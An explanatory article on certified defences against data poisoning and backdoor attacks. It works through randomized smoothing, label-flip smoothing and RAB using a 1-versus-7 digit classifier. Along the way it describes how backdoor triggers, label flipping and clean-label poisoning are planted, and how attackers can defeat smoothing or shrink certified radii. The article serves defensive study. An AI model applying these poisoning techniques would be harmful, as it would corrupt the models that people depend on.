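# Randomized Smoothing and Median-of-Means as Certified Defences against Data Poisoning and Backdoors

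## What are poisoning and backdoor attacks, and what does a certificate promise?

A certified defence against data poisoning is a training method for machine-learning models. It comes with a mathematical proof that a given prediction will stay the same as long as an attacker changes no more than a stated amount of the training data. Most of these proofs use one of two ideas. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the data many times and takes the most frequent answer. Median-of-means and related methods split the data into separate blocks, get an answer from each block, and take the median or the majority. In both cases, an attacker who stays within the stated limit can change some of the individual answers, but not enough to change the overall result.

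The models in question are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier learns from training data, a collection of examples that each pair an input with a label naming the right class. The numbers that make up an input are its features. After training, the classifier predicts a label for each unlabelled test input. A classifier that tells handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s is enough to illustrate every attack and every guarantee. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 13,007 training images of these two digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

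### The attacks

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change what the trained model does. Attackers usually have the opportunity to do this because developers gather data from web pages, user profiles and other sources they do not control. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early paper on a classical kind of classifier, points out that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often supply new examples for it.

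Some poisoning attacks need no access to the model once it is in use. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to read a particular 7 on a cheque as a 1. They add a few crafted images to the training data, wait for the developer to train the model, and then hand in the cheque unaltered. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) call this a targeted attack, and use "untargeted" for attacks that degrade the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs.

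A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the model misbehave when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for neural networks. In its best-known demonstration, a small yellow sticker made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In the digit example, the attacker picks 100 of the 7s, paints a white two-by-two-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to 1. The corruption ratio (the fraction of the training data the attacker controls) is then about 0.8%. Only the square supports the label 1 in those images, so the model learns to associate the two. If the attack works, the classifier labels any 7 with the white square as a 1 but still gets ordinary 7s right, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't alert the developer. In text, including the training text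 of large language models, the trigger can be a phrase.

An attacker can change only the labels or only the pixels. In label flipping, the attacker relabels some 7s as 1s and leaves every image unchanged, so no picture looks odd, though a person who checks images against labels would notice. For years label flipping was used mainly in attacks without a trigger, but *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) planted a backdoor by changing labels alone. In clean-label attacks, every label correctly describes its picture. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker takes genuine 1s, distorts them slightly so that their shape is harder to learn from, and adds the white square. The model then relies on the square, while a human inspector sees only slightly distorted 1s with the label 1.

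### Why proofs

Most defences against these attacks are empirical, meaning that their designers test them on known attacks and report how often those attacks still succeed. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observed in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, so a defence that stops the known ones may still fail against a new one. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) foresaw a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers study each new defence and get around it. They already had the example of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. It failed when other researchers varied the trigger's size, shape or position.

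Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. They also ran close to 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one of the defences they tested stopped the attacks without ruining the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

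Within its limits, a proof covers every attack of the stated size, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by people who know the defence in full. Those limits can be tight, though. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, judged certified defences generally weaker in practice than empirical ones, because real attacks tend not to satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

### How large is an attack?

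"Of the stated size" requires a way of measuring attacks, and the literature uses two that behave very differently.

One measures how far the features move. For a single image, take the change in each pixel, square it, add up the squares and take the square root; this is the L2 norm of the change. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extend it to a whole training set. If the attacker adds a change δᵢ to image i, the size of the attack is

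√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²).

Turning four black pixels white has an L2 norm of √4 = 2. Doing it to 100 images gives √(100 × 4) = 20.

The other measure counts examples, regardless of how much their pixels change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in one but not the other. Inserting or deleting an image adds 1. Altering an image adds 2, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the altered version. The backdoor in the digit example therefore has size 200. If the attacker had added 100 new stamped images instead of altering old ones, it would have had size 100.

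The two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Painting the white square at a tenth of its brightness reduces the L2 size from 20 to 2 but leaves the symmetric difference at 200. Replacing a single training image with one in which every black pixel is white and every white pixel is black gives a symmetric difference of only 2, but the L2 norm reaches √784 = 28, more than the whole backdoor at full brightness. The L2 measure also can't be applied to images the attacker inserts, since they have no original to subtract, and it ignores labels. A defence with a proof in one measure may therefore give no guarantee against an attack that is small only in the other. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes this objection to certification generally, and adds that some triggers, such as a real object in the scene, are not small changes to the input in any of the usual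 measures.

Some other papers count each altered example as 1, or count flipped labels or single pixels, so a radius of 10 may mean very different things in different papers.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof, for one test input, that no attack within a stated limit changes the prediction. Checking every possible attack is infeasible. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, note that if an attacker may modify 10 of 1,000 training examples, there are more than 10³⁰ possible poisoned training sets. Most certified defences, including smoothing and splitting the data into blocks, therefore change the training procedure so that its worst case is easy to bound. A newer line of work certifies standard training without changing it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this with exact optimization.

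The certified radius is the largest attack size that a certificate covers. It is a lower bound on the attack size needed to change a prediction. If a test image of a 7 has a certified radius of 10, no attack of size 10 or less changes its predicted label. An attack of size 11 might change it, or it might take an attack of size 50.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given size. Suppose a classifier gets 970 of 1,000 test digits right, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 10. Its certified accuracy is then 60% at size 10 and 97% at size 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Wang and colleagues certified 36% of their test images of 1s and 7s against changes to any two pixels or labels in total across the training data and the test input. They trained on only 100 images and called the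 method's effectiveness limited. Later work uses full-size benchmarks and covers larger attacks. For example, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies against changes to both training data and test input on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

A certificate guarantees that poisoning will not change a prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. If a classifier trained on clean data mistakes a sloppy 7 for a 1, a certificate for that image proves that poisoning will not change the mistake. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. A defender who doesn't know the true label can conclude from a certificate only that the prediction is stable.

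A certificate can be useful even though the defender's training set may already be poisoned and the defender may never have seen the clean data. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the poisoned set is within distance 10 of the clean one, the clean set is also within distance 10 of the poisoned one. A certificate with radius 10, computed from the data the defender holds, therefore covers the unknown clean set, and the prediction is the one that clean training would have given. The assumption that the attacker stayed within distance 10 needs separate evidence, such as knowing how many of the images came from strangers.

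Some certified defences bound the average loss on test data rather than certifying each input separately. In the defence studied by Steinhardt and colleagues, the defender discards images that lie too far from the average 1 or the average 7 and trains on the rest. The attacker can add images but cannot alter existing ones. The bound is approximate, and it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error and test error to agree closely and that discarding outliers has little effect on the clean data. In 2017, they certified that test error on 1s and 7s would stay below 7% when the attacker added poisoned images equal to 30% of the clean ones. This figure assumed that the defender knew the true averages. When the defender had to compute the averages from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%.

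A bound on average error does little to stop an attacker who needs one particular mistake, such as a misread digit on a forged cheque. An error rate of 7% leaves 70 mistakes in 1,000 digits, and the bound does not prevent the attacker from choosing one of them. Certificates for single inputs rule this out for the inputs they cover, without assuming that training and test data resemble each other. Most certified defences for neural networks from 2020 onwards take this form. These certificates also give a bound on average accuracy. If certified accuracy at size 10 is 60%, no attack of that size can push accuracy on those test images below 60%. The true worst case is probably milder, because each radius allows for the attack most damaging to that one image, whereas a real attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all of them.

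### Three promises

Papers use "robust to backdoors" for guarantees that differ a good deal. Write A(D, x) for the answer that a training procedure A gives on test input x after training on data D. Let D be the clean data and D′ the poisoned data, and let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with a trigger added. There are then three promises to keep apart, each holding for all attacks within the stated limit:

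(a) A(D′, x) = A(D, x) means that the prediction for a clean test input x stays the same when the training data change from D to D′. For example, an unaltered image of a 7 gets the same label whether or not somebody tampered with the training images.

(b) A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′). The model trained on poisoned data gives the triggered test input the same label as a model trained on clean data would. For example, a 7 with the white square gets whatever label a clean model would give that same image.

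(c) A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) means that neither the poisoned data nor the added trigger changes the answer. The poisoned model gives a 7 with the white square the same label that the clean model gives the plain 7.

Levine and Feizi's guarantee is promise (a). A certificate for the plain 7 does not apply to the stamped 7, which is a different input and may have a much smaller radius, or none. But the defender can compute a certificate for the stamped 7 when it arrives, and replacing x with x′ in (a) gives (b). Published certified accuracies for such methods usually describe clean test images, so they do not measure how often a triggered image would receive a certificate.

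Promise (b) removes only what the attacker gained by poisoning. If the white square also fools a cleanly trained model, both sides of the equation are wrong and the promise still holds. Weber and colleagues aim at (b), but their comparison model trains on the same images with the trigger removed *and the altered labels left in place*. In the example, that means 100 unstamped 7s still have the label 1. They state that label flipping is outside their guarantee. This is a substantial gap, because altered labels alone can plant a backdoor.

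Promise (c) is the strongest. Zhang and colleagues state it alongside promise (a) as the definition of robustness to a backdoor attack, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* gives it separate limits, R for the training data and ρ for the test input. Promise (c) implies the other two. If the test input is unchanged, (c) becomes (a), and applying (c) once with poisoned data and once with clean data gives (b). Getting from (b) to (c) also requires A(D, x′) = A(D, x), meaning that the trigger must not change a cleanly trained model's prediction.

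Promise (c) can also be too strong. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives an example that applies to this classifier. Drawing a horizontal line at the top of a 1 is a small change in pixels, but it should change the answer because the digit is now a 7. If the classifier's certificate is wide enough to cover that line, it must still answer 1.

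## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction, and why does smoothing the input not stop a backdoor?

Researchers first developed randomized smoothing against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time so that a model trained on untampered data gets them wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that became standard. This guarantee is easy to mistake for protection against backdoors because a trigger is also a change to the input.

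### The smoothed classifier

Take a base classifier f that tells 1s from 7s. To classify an image x, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel's change comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

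g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The defender chooses σ. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML* that g is the same as f at σ = 0, while at very large σ the noise hides the image and g returns the same label for every input.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most frequent label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns the same label for x + δ as for x whenever the L2 norm of the change δ is below

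R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the bell curve lies below 1.28. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and f correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image of a 7, the certified radius is 0.64, and if f correctly labels 99%, the radius is 1.16.

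### Where the radius comes from

When the attacker shifts the image by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The old and new distributions overlap, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class can change only by a limited amount, which the proof calculates.

The defender knows that f labels a share pA of the old cloud as 7, but not where those points lie. The defender therefore assumes that, of all the regions that hold a share pA of the old cloud, f labels as 7 the one that holds the least of the new cloud. To build this worst-case region, the defender ranks every point by the ratio of its density in the new cloud to its density in the old one, then collects points from the lowest ratio upwards until the region holds pA of the old cloud. Swapping any of them for left-out points with the same share of the old cloud can't reduce the region's share of the new cloud. This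 is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. So the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and Φ gives the share of each cloud on that side.

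In symbols, let X = x + ε be a random point of the old cloud and Y = x + δ + ε a random point of the new one. Their densities at a point z have the ratio

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which rises with δᵀ(z − x), the position of z along δ. Let S be the set of points where the ratio is at most t, with t set so that P(X ∈ S) = pA. Let T be the set of points that f labels as class A, and write T∖S for the points in T but not in S. Then

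P(Y ∈ T) − P(Y ∈ S)
= P(Y ∈ T∖S) − P(Y ∈ S∖T)
≥ t·[P(X ∈ T∖S) − P(X ∈ S∖T)]
= t·[P(X ∈ T) − P(X ∈ S)]
≥ 0.

The middle inequality holds because the ratio is above t outside S and at most t inside it. The last line holds because T contains at least a share pA of the old cloud. So f labels at least a share P(Y ∈ S) of the new cloud as A.

It remains to calculate that share. The quantity δᵀ(X − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, so S consists of the points where δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA). Moving to the new cloud raises the mean to ‖δ‖² and leaves the standard deviation alone. This gives

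P(f(Y) = A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For the runner-up B, the worst case collects the points with the highest ratios, and the same steps give

P(f(Y) = B) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A keeps its lead as long as the lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for B. Since Φ is increasing, this means Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share of correct labels from 90% to 61% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50% at worst.

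The radius R is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger one from pA and pB alone. For any change to the input longer than R, Cohen and colleagues use the flat-boundary classifier from the proof to construct a base classifier that has the same pA and pB but whose smoothed version changes its label. A particular network may still be stable over a far larger radius than the certified one. The same paper constructs a classifier whose smoothed version never changes its label but whose certified radius is close to zero.

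### Certifying by sampling

No formula gives pA for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the defender runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. The defender uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on pA and puts that bound into the two-class formula. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

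The confidence bound reduces the certified radius. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the label 7, the raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ. At an error rate of 0.001, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.976, which gives a radius of about 1.98σ. In return, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, and the defender can lower that error rate by sampling more.

Even unanimity doesn't yield an unlimited radius. If the true probability is p, the chance that all N copies get the top label is p^N. The lower confidence bound at error rate α is the p for which that chance equals α, or α^(1/N). For N = 1,000 and α = 0.001,

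0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.993, and Φ⁻¹(0.993) ≈ 2.46.

So with two classes and 1,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above about 2.46σ, even if f returns 7 for every possible input. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to about 3.8σ. Increasing σ also raises the limit, but the added noise makes the images harder to recognize and lowers pA.

It is easier for an attacker to make a smoothed classifier abstain than to make it return a wrong label. The attacker can cause repeated abstentions by altering an image so that its top two classes are almost tied. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the prediction procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image and 1% with 10,000.

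### What it certified, and at what price

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with ordinary accuracy of 67%. Certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph, since it covers changing one pixel value across its full range, or 100 values by a tenth of the range each. In a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the best sampling method certified 58.9% at radius 0.5.

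The base classifier also has to recognize noisy images, so developers usually train it on them. Lin and colleagues found that standard smoothing gave correct, certified predictions for 56.5% of ImageNet images with this training and only 0.4% without it.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. Several 2026 methods are much faster, but each weakens the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the base classifier's votes on the noisy copies, then subtracts a safety margin set using held-out images. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on four image datasets. The preparation takes as much computation as the method saves over roughly 50,000 to 100,000 certified images. But the main comparison allows every method an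 error rate of 25%, compared with 0.1% in 2019, and the margin is valid only if later inputs resemble the held-out ones, which an attacker's inputs may not.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does allow for altered inputs. Its method certifies an image if f is confident enough on a single noisy copy, with a threshold tuned on a few hundred fully certified images. This reduces the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are used to choose the label. The method guarantees only that, averaged over many inputs, it wrongly accepts a changed prediction at most 5% of the time. It also lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 47.6% to 28.0%. This trade-off may be worthwhile for auditing a large dataset, but not for defending against an attacker who needs one particular mistake.

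Lin and colleagues' method cuts the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds by not running the network on noisy copies of the image. Instead, it treats the network as approximately linear around the image and samples from a simple distribution fitted to that approximation. They describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the confidence bound covers only the sampling error, not the gap between the approximation and the real network, so the certificate can be wrong if the approximation is poor.

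### Smoothing a model that already has a backdoor

The theorem places no conditions on f, so it also holds for a backdoored f. Suppose the smoothed model labels a plain 7 correctly with a certified radius above 2. Painting the white two-by-two square on it changes the image by an L2 norm of 2, so the stamped image also gets the label 7, whatever the attacker did during training. Smoothing can defeat a backdoor in this way. Vafa and colleagues explain that one might hope for this because backdoors typically create abrupt local jumps in a model's output, which averaging over noise can remove.

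A radius of 2 is hard to certify, though. At σ = 0.5 it requires pA above 0.99997, and to establish that at an error rate of 0.001, a defender would need about 218,000 noisy copies, all classified the same way. At σ = 1 a pA of 0.977 is enough, but the typical noise on each pixel is as large as the range from black to white. An attacker can also choose a bigger square.

A small trigger doesn't settle the matter either, because of what the certificate compares. In the notation of the three promises, where D′ is the poisoned data and x′ the triggered input, smoothing the input certifies

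A(D′, x′) = A(D′, x).

This equation has the poisoned model on both sides and does not involve D, whereas promises (a), (b) and (c) all compare the poisoned model with a clean one. Combined with promise (a), the equation would imply promise (c), but adding noise to the test input does not help establish (a).

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker can exploit this when the defender buys a model from an untrusted supplier. Smoothing helps only if f is right on most of the points around the input, and a supplier who knows which input matters can corrupt the labels of that whole neighbourhood. The model then misclassifies most of the noisy copies, so the majority vote is wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary data barely changes, because the neighbourhood of one input is a tiny part of the space. Goldwasser and colleagues make the argument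 in a few sentences and run no experiment, but they cite an attack by Schneider and colleagues that defeats smoothing by poisoning the data of an honest training algorithm. Vafa and colleagues repeated the objection in April 2026.

Suppose the target is the 7 on the cheque, and that after the attack f labels 99% of its noisy copies as 1. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier returns 1 with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate is correct, because no change to the cheque image with an L2 norm below 1.16 will alter the label, but the label is wrong. The more noisy copies the attacker gets f to label as 1, the higher pA and the larger the certified radius, so a defender who takes a large radius as a sign of safety will trust this prediction more than most.

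The theorem does constrain the attacker a little. The smoothed classifier gives each point one label, so two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap. If a genuine 7 at distance 2 from the cheque image has a correct certificate of radius 1, the wrong answer on the cheque can't have a radius above 1. To use this limit, the defender would need a correctly labelled image that close to the target and would have to know which images to check.

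Goldwasser and colleagues' defence queries the model at random points that are each distributed like ordinary data, rather than at points near the input, and works out the answer for the target from those. Vafa and colleagues compare this to checking a faulty calculator by adding x and y as (x + r) + (y − r) for many random values of r and taking the most common result. To corrupt these queries, an attacker must reduce the model's overall accuracy, which a defender with clean samples can measure. One version combines the answers with a mean of medians, which is related to median-of-means. The proofs make a strong assumption about the task, that the correct labels are close to certain structured functions, such as linear functions and polynomials, and no such function is known for recognizing handwritten digits.

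### Poisoning that shrinks the radius

An attacker can also leave most labels correct and attack the certificates. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* They changed pixel values in training images from one target class by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept every training label correct and trained models from scratch on the altered data. They then certified 500 unaltered test images from the target class and averaged the results over five training runs.

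The experiment prepared models for smoothing in three ways: plain training on noisy images, as in 2019; MACER, which trains directly for a large certified radius; and SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples built against the smoothed classifier. The results below are for the class "ship" in CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Misclassified images and abstentions count as 0 in the average radius, and certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius above 0.

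| Training method | Average certified radius, clean → poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.52 → 0.06 | 86% → 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 84% → 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 79% → 56% |

The average radius fell by 25% to 89% across all three methods, both datasets and every noise level tested. Faint watermarks of the same maximum strength had much less effect, so the damage came from the design of the changes rather than their size. Poisoned images designed against one training method also worked against the other two, and against larger networks. Mehra and colleagues did not try the attack on ImageNet because it would have required too much computation.

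Mehra and colleagues also tested a standard poisoning attack, designed for ordinary training, that altered every training image of the target class. It cut an ordinary model's accuracy on ships from 93% to below 1%, but had almost no effect on a base classifier trained on noisy images, whose accuracy stayed at 88%. This result could have given a defender false confidence, because training with noise did not prevent poisoning once the attacker took the noise into account.

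The certificates remained valid, since each one applies to the poisoned model it came from, but the poisoning made the model less stable. Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed CIFAR-10 models directly at test time and found that poisoning had reduced the average change needed to fool them from an L2 norm of 1.75 to 0.13. A guarantee against this kind of damage has to cover the training set, so later defences also add noise to the training data.

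## How can smoothing be applied to the training data?

Cohen and colleagues' theorem places no conditions on the function f, so f can be the whole procedure h(x, D), which trains a model on a dataset D and uses that model to label a test input x. To smooth h, the defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to each copy, trains a separate model on each, and returns the label that most of the models give to x. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the training set can't overturn it.

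The certificate now compares models trained on different datasets, as promises (a), (b) and (c) require. It needs far more computation, because each vote takes a training run rather than one pass through a trained network. The proof holds only if the data that the attacker may have changed influence the prediction solely through the noisy copies.

Which attacks the certificate covers depends on what the defender randomizes.

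### Noise on the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) randomizes only the labels. Each training label flips independently with probability q, and the certified radius is the number of labels an attacker can change without altering the prediction.

Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let p be the probability that a model trained on randomly flipped labels gives the majority answer. To overturn the majority, an attacker must bring p down to 1/2, and this takes a shift in the distribution of noisy labels with a KL divergence of at least −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Changing one label shifts the distribution by (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). Because the flips are independent, the shifts add up, and the prediction stays the same if the attacker changes at most

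r = −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

labels, rounded down.

The formula certifies label flips only when the majority is very large. With q = 0.1, a p of 0.99 gives 0.9, which rounds down to zero flips, and a p of 0.9999 gives two. Even if the defender trained 100,000 models and all of them agreed, the confidence bound on p at an error rate of 0.001 would certify only two flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier. A fixed network first turns each image into a short list of features. Least squares then finds the weights that best predict the labels, coded as 0 and 1, from those features. The score for a test image has the form

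α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training image i and αᵢ depends only on the images. The classifier answers 1 if the score is at least 1/2. Random flips turn the score into a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that such a sum lands on the other side of 1/2. The defender gets a lower bound on p from a short calculation, without training any more models. The calculation doesn't give the exact value of p, but it has no sampling error and can establish values of p that no sample could.

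Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on Dogfish, a dataset with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test images, an attacker could make an undefended model give the wrong answer by changing at most 23 labels. They certified 81.3% of the test images at 23 flips, and certified accuracy stayed above 50% until the attacker changed more than 5% of the labels. They used q = 0.0001. By the formula above, a certificate for 23 flips at that noise level requires 1 − p below 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

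On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 label flips and stayed above chance up to 427, a little under 1% of the 50,000 labels. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 94.5%, against 99.1% for an undefended model. Less noise worked better on harder datasets, because even a few wrong labels eroded the majority. These results are from 2020. A slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p.

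The features must not depend on labels the attacker could have changed. To distinguish 1s from 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the feature network on the other eight digits. For CIFAR-10, they used a method that learns from images without labels.

They also describe their method as the first certified defence against clean-label attacks, arguing that altering an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to altering the label. The proof doesn't support this, because it holds the images fixed while the labels vary, and an attacker who alters an image changes the weights αᵢ.

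### Noise on pixels and labels together

Wang and colleagues randomized the training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of the test image all at once. They first made every pixel fully black or fully white, then flipped each pixel and each label with probability 0.1. They trained 10,000 small neural networks, each on its own noisy copy of the 100 training images, and used the same networks for all 1,000 test images.

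Their certificate counts changed entries wherever they occur, so it gives promise (c). But in 2020 they certified only 36% of test images, and against only two changes.

Even if all 10,000 networks had agreed on every image, the method could not have certified robustness to three changed entries. At an error rate of 0.001, a unanimous vote still allows a 0.07% chance that a network gives a different answer. Before the attack, the noise produces all three of the attacker's values with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. After the attack, the noise leaves all three in place with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. In the worst case, networks give a different answer only when the noise produces all three of the attacker's values. The attack then multiplies the probability of a different answer by 729, from 0.07% to just over 50%, and the majority changes. With two changed entries, the factor is only 81, and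 the probability rises to less than 6%.

More noise would raise this limit, but the networks already had to learn from images with a tenth of the pixels wrong and a tenth of the labels flipped.

### The condition behind RAB

Weber and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels of every training image and leave the labels unchanged. They start from a condition, stated in terms of hypothesis testing, that holds for any kind of noise.

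Imagine a statistician who sees one noisy dataset and must decide whether it came from the original data or from the attacked data. A type I error means answering "attacked" when the data are original, and a type II error means answering "original" when they are attacked. Let β\*(a) be the smallest type II error that any test can achieve with a type I error of at most a. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test that achieves it. The smoothed prediction A is safe from the attack if

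β\*(1 − pA) + β\*(pB) > 1,

where pA is a lower bound on the probability of the top label A and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label.

The condition follows from using the models' answers to test whether the training data is original or attacked. In the first test, the answer A counts as a verdict of "original". A appears with probability at least pA on original data, so the type I error is at most 1 − pA. The type II error is the probability of A on attacked data, which is therefore at least β\*(1 − pA). In the second test, the runner-up answer B counts as a verdict of "attacked". The type I error is at most pB, so the probability of B on attacked data is at most 1 − β\*(pB). The condition requires the lower bound for A to exceed the upper bound for B.

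The condition is tight, meaning that if it fails, Weber and colleagues can construct a training procedure with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer changes. If the noise has a limited range and the attack shifts the data further than the noise can reach, one sample is enough to tell which dataset it came from. β\* is then zero, and no majority is large enough for a certificate.

### The Gaussian bound

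With Gaussian noise, the calculation is the same as for a single image, in many more dimensions. The 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s form one long vector with about 10.2 million entries. An attack moves this vector by its L2 size,

S = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²).

The smallest type II errors are then

β\*(1 − pA) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − S/σ) and β\*(pB) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pB) − S/σ),

and their sum exceeds 1 exactly when

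S < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is Cohen and colleagues' radius again, but all the changes to all the images now have to fit inside it together. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r images, then S = √r·‖δ‖, and the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For the backdoor with a white two-by-two square on 100 images, S is 20. A defender who trains 1,000 models can certify at most 2.46σ, even if all of them give the same prediction. Covering this backdoor would take a σ above 8, more than eight times the whole range from black to white. With a more usable σ of 0.5, the largest certifiable trigger on 100 images has an L2 norm of 0.123 per image, equivalent to painting the square at 6% of its full brightness. This limit falls as the attacker alters more images.

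Weber and colleagues also derive a bound for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between a and b. It requires

1 − (pA − pB)/2 < ∏ᵢ∏ⱼ (1 − |δᵢⱼ|/(b − a)),

where δᵢⱼ is the change to pixel j of image i and any negative factor counts as zero. Every altered pixel multiplies the right-hand side by a number below 1, so small changes to many pixels soon exhaust the bound. For uniform noise with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the square could have only about 0.3% of its full brightness. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gives the larger radius.

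### What the certificate compares

RAB's bound contains nothing about labels, which is why its comparison model still trains on the altered ones. If ỹᵢ is the label of image i in the poisoned data, the two training sets are

D′ = {(xᵢ + δᵢ, ỹᵢ)} and D° = {(xᵢ, ỹᵢ)}.

For a triggered test input x′, the certificate guarantees

A(D′, x′) = A(D°, x′).

Only the training pixels differ between the two sides. Promise (b) has the clean data D in place of D°.

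If the attacker has changed no labels, D° = D and the two guarantees are the same. RAB's certificate is therefore, in effect, a guarantee against clean-label attacks. For example, it covers an attacker who distorts genuine 1s and adds a faint square to them, as long as the distortions and squares together stay within the radius. Weber and colleagues sometimes describe the guarantee as a match with "the clean training set", which is accurate only for attacks that don't change any labels.

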